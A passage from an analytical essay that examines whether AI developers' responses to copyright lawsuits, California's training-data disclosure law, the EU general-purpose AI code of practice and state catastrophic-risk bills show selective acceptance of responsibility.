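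The settlement covers about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. Statutory damages would have totalled about $360 million at the minimum of $750 per work, or about $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up claims over its past conduct but kept any claims over what Claude writes. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

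The payment is weak evidence that Anthropic accepted responsibility. Almost any company would settle if it had lost on the central issue and faced a trial that might cost tens of billions of dollars. Before settling, Anthropic had argued that its pirated copies were fair use too, because it had acquired them for training. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's rulings.

### Kadrey v. Meta and the market for books

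Two days after Alsup's ruling on fair use, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative, but he thought its effect on the market mattered more, and he considered three ways training might harm the market.

The first alleged harm was that Meta's model might reproduce the books, but the evidence showed that it could not produce more than about fifty words of any of them. The second was that authors lost the fees Meta would have paid for a training licence. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because authors are entitled to those fees only if training without a licence is unlawful. The third was that a model trained on books could flood the market with competing ones. A reader who buys a machine-written romance might not buy one by a human author, even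 if the two have no sentences in common.

Chhabria thought this third argument, market dilution, would often succeed. But the thirteen authors had barely raised it and offered no useful evidence, so he ruled against them. He stressed that his decision bound only these authors and that he had not found Meta's conduct lawful in general. He also did not rule on a claim that Meta had shared parts of the books with other users while downloading them.

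Alsup had rejected the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. The comparison is weak, because no school produces writers nearly as quickly or cheaply as a language model produces text. A court would still need evidence that training on copyrighted books had reduced sales.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both rulings depended on the evidence before each judge, and that the Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that some training would be fair use and some would not. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in 2026 the thirteen authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, citing the conflicting decisions.

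### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that such copying was a rare bug and that the newspaper had used misleading prompts to produce it.

In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main infringement claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision left fair use open. The case could be a harder test of that defence than *Bartz* or *Kadrey*, because the newspaper alleges both that the chatbot's output copies its articles and that it has lost readers, who have less reason to subscribe if a chatbot gives them the substance of an article.

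### The first appeals ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's ruling against Ross. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this as the first decision by an American appeals court on AI training and copyright. The court found that 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which summarise points of law in judicial opinions, were original enough for copyright, and that Ross's use of them was not fair use because it was building a competitor. Ross had obtained the material through another company, LegalEase, after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence.

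Commentators disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Mills reads it as excluding fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision threatens chatbot developers. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court made a point of saying this was not a generative AI case.

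Mills's reading is probably too broad. Ross's tool searched for existing judicial opinions and did not write new text, and it competed directly with Westlaw, the database Ross had copied from. A chatbot trained on novels does not replace any one novel so directly, though a chatbot that answers legal questions comes closer to replacing Westlaw. The ruling also binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, while the *Kadrey* and *New York Times* cases are in California and New York.

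### What "untested" does not cover

The defence that the law was untested applies to some of what developers did much better than to the rest.

| Conduct | Was the law untested? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general-purpose model on purchased books | Yes | Fair in *Bartz* |
| Training a direct competitor on a rival's material | Mostly, though direct competition usually weighs against fair use | Not fair in *Ross* |
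| Keeping pirated books in a permanent library | No | Not fair in *Bartz* |
| Downloading pirated books in order to train | Partly, because the purpose was new but the source was plainly unlawful | Alsup doubted it could be fair; Chhabria treated it as part of fair training |
| Sharing pirated books with other users while downloading | No | Left open in *Kadrey* |
| Giving users long copied passages | Mostly not, though courts had not settled who answers for a model's output | Left open in *The New York Times* |

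Developers cannot have thought the pirate libraries were legitimate. In 2015, a New York court ordered Library Genesis, which both Anthropic and Meta later used, to stop distributing a publisher's works. Alsup's ruling quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books lawfully. Meta discussed licences with publishers before it turned to the pirated copies.

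Anthropic could have tested its theory without piracy. At an assumed average price of $20, seven million books would have cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. Scanning would have added to the cost, and some books would have been out of print. But under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could lawfully have scanned the books it bought and trained on them. The merits defence therefore explains only why Anthropic trained on books without a licence, while cost avoidance also explains why it declined to buy them.

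Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 and alleged, among other things, that it had circumvented technological protections. The circumvention claim concerns how a developer gets its data, so a ruling that training is fair use would not necessarily defeat it.

### Asking governments for the answer

A developer that defends itself by arguing that the law is untested should be willing to let courts test it. In February 2025, while the main cases were pending, the White House invited proposals for its AI Action Plan. Developers submitted theirs in March. OpenAI urged the government to protect a "freedom to learn" by "preserving American AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material". It argued that the United States could lose its lead to China if Chinese companies copied freely while American companies lacked fair use.

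In its submission, Google praised fair use and exceptions for text and data mining for letting developers avoid "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". Anthropic focused its submission on security, export controls and energy, and did not raise copyright, although it was defending *Bartz* at the time.

OpenAI and Google urged the government to preserve fair use for training, which they presented as existing law, but they did not explicitly ask for immunity. Their lawyers were making the same argument in court, where the dispute was over whether existing law protected training. Both companies wanted the government to support their position rather than leave the question to judges alone.

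There was nothing improper about the companies' submissions. Hundreds of actors, musicians and film-makers also lobbied the White House, signing a letter that urged it to reject the companies' position, and elected officials are entitled to decide how far copyright should extend. But the submissions do weaken the argument that developers resisted authors' claims only because courts had not yet ruled. The Action Plan, published that July, did not address copyright.

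The same two companies took a similar position in Britain, which has no general fair use defence. When the government proposed to allow commercial training unless rights holders opted out, both companies said in 2025 that they wanted a broader exception. They had defended existing law where they expected it to favour them, but asked for new law in Britain, where it did not. Most industries do this, but it is in some tension with Google's general argument that existing law is enough for present harms.

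Ross told the Third Circuit in March 2026 that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross lost six months later.

### A duty that needs no finding of infringement

California's AB 2013 is another test of the developers' defence, because it applies whether or not training is fair use. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, and since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. An author who suspects that a company copied her work could use the summary to decide whether to sue.

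The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics that California requires developers to cover in a summary of their training data. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), whether the data include copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets, and when the data were collected. The law covers systems released since January 2022.

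AB 2013 imposes a modest disclosure duty. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator might learn of a source and a collection period worth checking, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The law sets no penalty of its own, and California would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

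### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before California's AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company made three constitutional claims, which it detailed in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

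The first claim relies on the Takings Clause, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. Such secrets are valuable only while rivals don't know them, so forced publication would destroy the property. In its motion, xAI gives the example of a developer that trains a legal model on sources less obvious than court websites. A competitor that learned of those sources could collect the same data.

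The claim is premature because AB 2013 does not specify how detailed a summary must be. In the example, a competitor would learn nothing useful from "publicly available legal data" but might from the name of an obscure archive. The law's reach back to 2022 gives xAI a better argument, because the company began training its first models before California passed the law and could have expected to keep their data secret. This argument is weaker for Grok 4.1, which xAI began training in May 2025.

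xAI also claims that the law compels it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, and that terms such as "dataset" and "high-level summary" are unconstitutionally vague. It argues that consumers care about how well a model performs, and that only competitors would benefit from details of its data. This overlooks authors and artists, who have an obvious interest in knowing where a developer got its data.

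Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the California law on 4 March 2026. He found that xAI was entitled to sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he thought the trade-secret claim was too abstract, according to PPC Land. For the speech claim, he treated the summaries the law requires as commercial information and applied an intermediate standard, which asks whether a law directly advances a substantial government interest without going further than necessary. He saw "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win on this claim. In addressing the vagueness claim, he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

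xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied that xAI had not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. Two groups of outsiders filed briefs supporting the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes one of them, which argues that large technology companies control information about their systems and that laws like this one can loosen that control. The other came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), written with 28 scholars and civil society groups.

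The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ended. The question was fair because the law's list of twelve topics is not exhaustive. The court is considering only whether to block the law temporarily. It had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remains in force.

### The catastrophic-risk framework in the same file

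xAI had in fact published a training-data summary, at the end of the document in which it set out its catastrophic-risk framework under SB 53. xAI (2025) dated the document 30 December, the day after it sued. The same company, in the same week, complied with a disclosure law on catastrophic risks and challenged one on training data.

xAI reveals more in the document's framework than in its data summary. In the framework, it commits to specific limits, such as releasing a model only if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the data summary, xAI says it trained on "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (fragments of text) from the public internet, third parties, users, contractors and its own systems. On copyright, it says the datasets include public-domain data and data it has "the necessary rights" to use. This does not directly answer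 whether the datasets contain copyrighted work, because a company that relies on fair use may also believe it has the necessary rights.

The difference in treatment looks like selective responsibility, but trade secrets could explain part of it. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such provision. Adding one would deal with most of xAI's first claim, and xAI's response to that amendment would be good evidence of its motives.

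The compelled-speech claim is harder to explain this way, since redaction would not remove it. SB 53 also requires a company to publish information it might prefer to withhold. Sokhansanj writes that xAI's argument, if courts accepted it, would also call SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question. xAI's legal theory therefore covers both kinds of law, but the company sued over only one. Cost avoidance explains this at least as well as selective responsibility, because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and keep its secrets. xAI's later lawsuit against Colorado's discrimination law fits either explanation.

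xAI has also published a summary of Grok 4.5's training data under European law. Kieran Maynard found that it gave a comparable record of source categories, but that its size bands were too broad to show how much data xAI had used relative to others. If disclosure on that scale does not harm xAI in Europe, it is hard to see why it would in California, though the company may still fear that California will ask for more.

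### How other developers complied

OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries and did not sue. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI briefly addressed each of the twelve topics, while Anthropic followed the list more formally and added explanations. Neither company named specific datasets. According to Popular AI, OpenAI grouped its sources into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is similarly general, and refers to "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

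In *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that Anthropic and its peers do not take the law seriously, and says that Anthropic's training data summary looks as if a chatbot wrote it. Whether authors can learn anything from the summary matters more than who or what drafted it. A writer who reads that a company used public and licensed data still does not know whether it used her novel, or whether it got its books from a shop or a pirate library.

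The law is partly to blame because, as PYMNTS notes, it does not define the required level of detail or set out how developers can protect trade secrets while complying. Developers could publish more than the minimum, but they have little reason to provide evidence to people who might sue them. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* likewise found that Anthropic's privacy documentation did not make clear which specific sources were relevant to Claude 4.

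OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance is therefore weak evidence of their motives, because publishing a general summary is very little burden. It does undermine xAI's claim that the law would "gut the AI industry". If California began requiring companies to name their datasets, complying without suing would be much stronger evidence that a company accepts a duty to disclose them.

### What licensing deals concede

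Some developers pay for some of their training data. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp, among others, and Amazon has one with The New York Times. Critics sometimes treat these deals as an admission that training requires permission.

Signing a licensing agreement with a publisher is not a legal admission that an AI developer needs permission to train on the publisher's work. In a 1994 case about a parody of a pop song, the Supreme Court said that asking for permission does not weaken a claim of fair use, because the user may simply want to avoid a lawsuit. The agreements can also cover things that fair use would not provide, such as access to paywalled archives, a steady supply of new articles, or the right to show readers long extracts. The price of a deal therefore does not show how much of it was for training.

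The deals show that paying is practical, at least for large publishers. This weakens Google's complaint about unpredictable and lengthy negotiations, though bargaining with hundreds of thousands of individual authors would be much harder. The *Bartz* settlement suggests a way around that problem, since it pays for each work on a single list without separate negotiations. But it needed a court to set it up, and it covered books that Anthropic had already taken.

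Licensing also carries a legal risk for developers, because each deal is evidence of a market for training data, and a court may count the loss of that market against fair use. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to do so, but Judge Bibas did in the *Ross* case. Signing licences despite this risk is some evidence of a developer's good faith.

The largest deals have gone to companies with valuable archives and the money to sue, and a developer concerned only with cost would pay those companies first. Individual authors in *Bartz* received an offer only after they won a ruling on piracy and the right to sue as a class. A developer that paid into a scheme open to any author, before a court or legislature required it, would be much harder to accuse of paying only those who could take it to court.

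## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both copyright and catastrophic risk. American developers face copyright claims in federal courts and catastrophic-risk bills mostly in state legislatures, so a company that treats the two subjects differently can cite the different settings as the reason. The code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and a company can sign one chapter without the others.

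The comparison is unusually clean because the chapters cover the same market, came out on the same day, and rest on legal duties overseen by one regulator, the Commission's AI Office. Malta's data protection authority reports in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (IDPC, 2025) that 13 independent experts developed the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders. Peukert and Castets-Renard were responsible for the copyright commitments (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*, 2025), while the chairs of three other working groups led the drafting on safety. A company could therefore honestly think that one chapter was better drafted than another.

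### What the chapters ask

Under the transparency chapter, a developer fills in a standard form describing its model, for the AI Office and for companies that build products on the model. The transparency and copyright chapters are meant for every developer of a general-purpose model. The safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

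EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. The code's copyright chapter, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, mainly applies this rule to web crawlers. For example, a newspaper can opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit, and a signatory's crawler must obey it.

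| Subject | Copyright chapter | Safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | A policy for complying with EU copyright law | A framework with measurable risk tiers and safeguards for each |
| Main restriction | No bypassing paywalls, ignoring opt-outs or crawling sites that European authorities recognise as persistent pirates | No release or further development unless the developer finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin |
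| Safeguards on the model | Proportionate measures against output that infringes copyright | Measures that withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and protection against theft |
| Reports to the AI Office | None | The unredacted framework, and a report on each model by its release, usually updated every six months for the most capable |
| Outside scrutiny | A contact point and complaints procedure for rights holders | Free access for independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
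| When something goes wrong | Handle complaints within a reasonable time | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Publication | Details of crawlers; a summary of the policy is optional | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risks |

The safety chapter involves far more work than the copyright chapter, which does not require a signatory to buy a licence or pay an author. The copyright chapter's rules on collecting data apply to web crawling, so they may not cover a developer that downloads a ready-made pirate library, as Anthropic and Meta did. The chapter also states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law, so authors keep their right to sue.

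The safety chapter also covers harms that are not catastrophic. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider discrimination, public mental health, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images when looking for other risks. If a developer learns that its model's involvement led to a person's death, it must report this within ten days. The chapter could therefore apply to a European case like Adam Raine's.

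### Who signed, and the reasons they gave

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole code in September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had not signed any of it. No large developer has changed its position since 2025. The Commission had listed 28 names in April 2026, but the companies no longer listed, such as Accexible, were small.

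xAI announced its decision in a post quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It said that it "supports AI safety", but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly (an) over-reach". The post named no particular measure and gave no separate reason for refusing the transparency chapter.

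Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had rejected the whole code two weeks earlier. He complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice* adds that he shared European businesses' concern that this overreach would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe.

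Google had much the same complaints but signed anyway. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google objected to "departures from EU copyright law", steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. Its complaints went beyond copyright, so Google does well on the parity test here.

In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the code's approval by the AI Board, which represents the member states. The company called for simpler rules, especially for start-ups, and urged the EU to consider how regulation affects the supply of training data. It did not directly criticize the copyright chapter.

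Anthropic gave almost entirely safety reasons for supporting the code. It said the code built on Anthropic's own catastrophic-risk framework, and it singled out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not mention copyright, though a judge had ruled against its library of pirated books the month before. But Anthropic signed all three chapters, when it could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did.

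### The patchwork complaint in Europe

The European code is a single set of rules, so developers cannot object to it on the ground that laws would differ from state to state. OpenAI raised that objection to California's SB 1047 and later signed the whole European code, as the merits defence predicts. xAI and Meta refused to sign the full code because they considered its rules too demanding.

The two companies could have made a version of the patchwork complaint, but neither relied on it in its statement. European copyright law is still partly national because member states implement EU directives through their own laws. The copyright chapter makes each signatory responsible for checking that its policy complies with every country's version.

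xAI's choice is one of the closest matches in any of these disputes to the selective-responsibility charge. On the same day and under the same regulator, it accepted the chapter on catastrophic risks and refused the one on copying. Cost avoidance fits less easily, since the safety chapter takes more work. But paperwork may not have been xAI's main concern. A frontier developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities anyway, whereas obeying every opt-out could deprive it of useful data, and a public record of its crawlers could help rights holders sue.

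xAI invoked trade secrets against California's training-data law, but they do not explain well why it signed the code's safety chapter and not its copyright chapter. The safety chapter requires xAI to describe each model's training method and data to the AI Office, and to supply a detailed account of its architecture on request. The AI Office must keep commercial information confidential, which could explain why xAI accepted these disclosures but not California's public summaries. However, the copyright chapter does not require xAI to publish its training data. That requirement comes from a separate duty in the AI Act, which applies to xAI whether or not it signs.

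Meta's refusal is evidence against selectivity, because it rejected the safety chapter too. Meta had published its own catastrophic-risk framework, so it was willing to make promises about catastrophic risks but not to have a regulator check them, which fits cost avoidance. A more sympathetic explanation is that Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and the safety chapter expects a developer to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, which is impossible once people have copies. Kaplan's published objections were more general than this.

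### Did the copyright chapter go too far?

The charge of overreach has some basis. The AI Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. The Act does not mention a complaints procedure or safeguards on a model's output. But a policy that ignored infringing output would be a poor way to comply with copyright law. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the code describes itself as guidance on existing obligations "without creating new ones".

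Drafters had also softened the copyright chapter before companies had to decide whether to sign. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reported that the third draft dropped the performance indicators and merely encouraged companies to publish information about their compliance. The draft also replaced a duty to ensure lawful access with a promise not to circumvent technical protections, a change COMMUNIA welcomed.

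Bruegel (2025), an independent economics think tank in Brussels, called the third draft "still unnecessarily restrictive on copyright", though it agreed that models should not reproduce protected works or train on pirated ones. Authors were not suing Bruegel, so its criticism is good evidence that a company could have objected honestly too.

A conflict with American law is a more specific explanation. The American fair use doctrine has no formal opt-out, so a California court might allow training on a German newspaper's articles even if the newspaper had barred crawlers. A signatory's crawler would have to skip those articles wherever the company trained its models. This restriction burdens an American developer but does not force it to break either country's law, since fair use permits copying and does not require it.

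Refusing to sign does not remove the conflict, because the AI Act itself requires a policy on opt-outs, and its preamble says this requirement applies wherever the training took place. By refusing, xAI kept the freedom to argue for a less demanding way of meeting the requirement. Google and OpenAI faced the same conflict and gave up that freedom by signing.

### What a signature is worth

Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with duties it already has. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories benefit from increased trust and that companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing may have slightly hurt American companies politically, because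 the US administration accused the Commission of forcing them to sign.

The AI Act's duties apply to everyone in the market, whether or not they sign the code, so signing costs a company only the difference between following the code and using the cheapest alternative the AI Office would accept. A company that cared only about costs might well sign if it expected to comply anyway. The signatures of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are therefore weak evidence that they accept responsibility for copying, though they count against the claim that these companies resist every rule on present harms. xAI's refusal is more informative, because the company gave up an easier way to prove compliance to keep more freedom over how it handles copyright.

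Signing also carried little immediate risk. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the duties took effect in August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. For models already on the market, enforcement does not begin until August 2027. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies to both the Act's copyright duties and its safety duties, so it does not explain why xAI treated them differently.

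In 2026 OpenAI backed a second European code, on marking AI-generated content. This was its first visible support for a labelling rule since California's AB 3211. Compliance again probably required little change, because OpenAI's images already carried such marks.

### Whether signatories have kept to the code

Most of the evidence about compliance is confidential. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. The Office expected developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way, and it asked developers of the most advanced models extra questions about safety. The requests show that the duties now have some force, but they don't show how well developers have met them.

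*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published two days before enforcement began, reports OpenAI's own account of how its practices match the code. A company's description of its own compliance is useful mainly because others can later hold the company to it.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both had signed the chapter that requires prompt incident reports. The questioning does not establish a breach, and an incident can happen even when a developer follows every procedure. But if either company reported late or overlooked a risk it had promised to assess, its signature would be much weaker evidence of its commitment to the code.

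The AI Office may also lack the staff to check compliance. The safety chapter's drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and in October 2026 the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

xAI's record raises doubts about the one chapter it did sign. Grok's sexualised images appeared within six months of its announcement. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number that showed child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more. The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, and has not found that xAI broke the code. xAI could argue that the safety chapter covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and that much simpler software can undress a photograph. Still, the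 chapter names both child abuse material and intimate images among the risks a signatory must consider, so xAI had committed itself to at least asking whether Grok could produce them.

There is less evidence on the copyright chapter, although outsiders can more easily check compliance with part of it. A publisher can look in its server logs to see whether a signatory's declared crawler obeyed robots.txt, but the logs don't show whether the developer got the same articles through someone else's crawler. The chapter leaves that question to ordinary copyright law.

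## Catastrophic-risk laws in California, New York and Massachusetts

The European code let developers accept rules on catastrophic risk while refusing rules on copying. Several American states have passed or considered laws that deal only with catastrophic risk. The parity test compares developers' responses to these laws with their responses to laws on present harms.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could help cause a "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure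 that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

The final bill also imposed a duty of reasonable care, which only public officials could enforce. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million.

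OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they were a matter of national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended". Meta objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with modified copies of open models, and that it relied on safety standards that did not yet exist. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said in late August that California should probably pass the bill.

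Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to punish developers mainly after a catastrophe, not for precautions that an official thought inadequate. It also wanted legislators to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and a rule that operators of large computing clusters identify their customers. Legislators dropped the agency and largely confined fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, but they kept the customer checks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this" and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous (quoted in Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024).

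Anthropic roughly met the amendment test for an honest objector, though the amendments also reduced its own exposure. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition on the same day, about a week after Wiener announced the amendments. It mainly objected that states should not regulate frontier models at all, which no amendment to a state bill could have resolved.

### Two accounts of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He said the bill singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

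Amodei gave his own account in a December 2026 post replying to a critic of Anthropic's record. A Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He writes that Anthropic concluded early on that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and that all the large companies detested it far more than ordinary legislation. (Anthropic had about 500 staff and did not count itself as large.) Amodei spent weeks on the text, drafted alternative structures and wrote most of the letter proposing amendments. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic did not think it could concede more and still have a bill worth supporting.

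Supporters describe the bill as much milder. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, calls it light-touch and flexible because it let each developer choose its own safeguards, barred suits by private parties and capped penalties at a level unlikely to ruin anyone. He also points out that the sponsors had fixed some of the vagueness, for example by excluding cases in which a model merely repeated information available elsewhere.

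Salib is judging the bill's text and Amodei is judging its politics, so both could be right. Amodei talked to the companies, so he is a useful witness to what they said in private. But he runs one of their competitors, and he was defending his own conduct more than two years later. He is also wrong that all the large companies disliked the bill, unless he did not count xAI among them. His claim about the veto is hard to check because no large company ever became neutral. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed and that more modest ones, which matched what companies already did, became law. This supports his political judgement, though one reason the strict bills failed is that the companies fought them.

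Amodei argues that AI safety advocates helped create the anti-regulation coalition of 2025 and 2026 by pushing too strong a bill in too partisan a way. Perhaps they did, but the coalition also had business reasons to form. If his description of the companies is accurate, they hated a catastrophic-risk bill more than almost any other legislation they had faced, which counts heavily against the selective-responsibility charge.

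### SB 53 and what legislators took out

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on AI regulation, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to match its findings. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. It also protects employees who report dangers.

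SB 53 does not impose a duty of reasonable care, prescribe tests or ban the release of a dangerous model. Legislators weakened the bill further shortly before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025), they dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections (California Assembly, 2025). Risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally became confidential summaries for the state's emergency services office. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes how few people the final text protects.

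A $1 million fine is trivial for a frontier developer. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) puts Anthropic's revenue at about $7 billion a year. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 75 minutes.

Even after these cuts, the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it again. They may have had fair objections to what remained, but they kept opposing the bill after it had lost most of its expensive duties, much as the U.S. Chamber did in Colorado. The same associations also opposed the chatbot bills that year.

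In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI complained of a patchwork of state rules and asked California to align its rules with national and emerging global standards. It compared state regulation of AI to tangling the Space Race in state rules on transistors. OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code's safety chapter is more demanding than SB 53, so OpenAI was not asking for weaker standards. But it had already agreed to sign the code, and its proposal would have left California little to enforce.

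OpenAI also had influence in private. According to an article that Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, reposted, OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input into the California and New York laws, and both largely reflect its preferred policies. Amodei's account is compatible with this. He writes, in 凤凰网科技's translation, that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for SB 53, but that the bill's author had to compromise to get one other large AI company to be at least neutral. He does not name the company.

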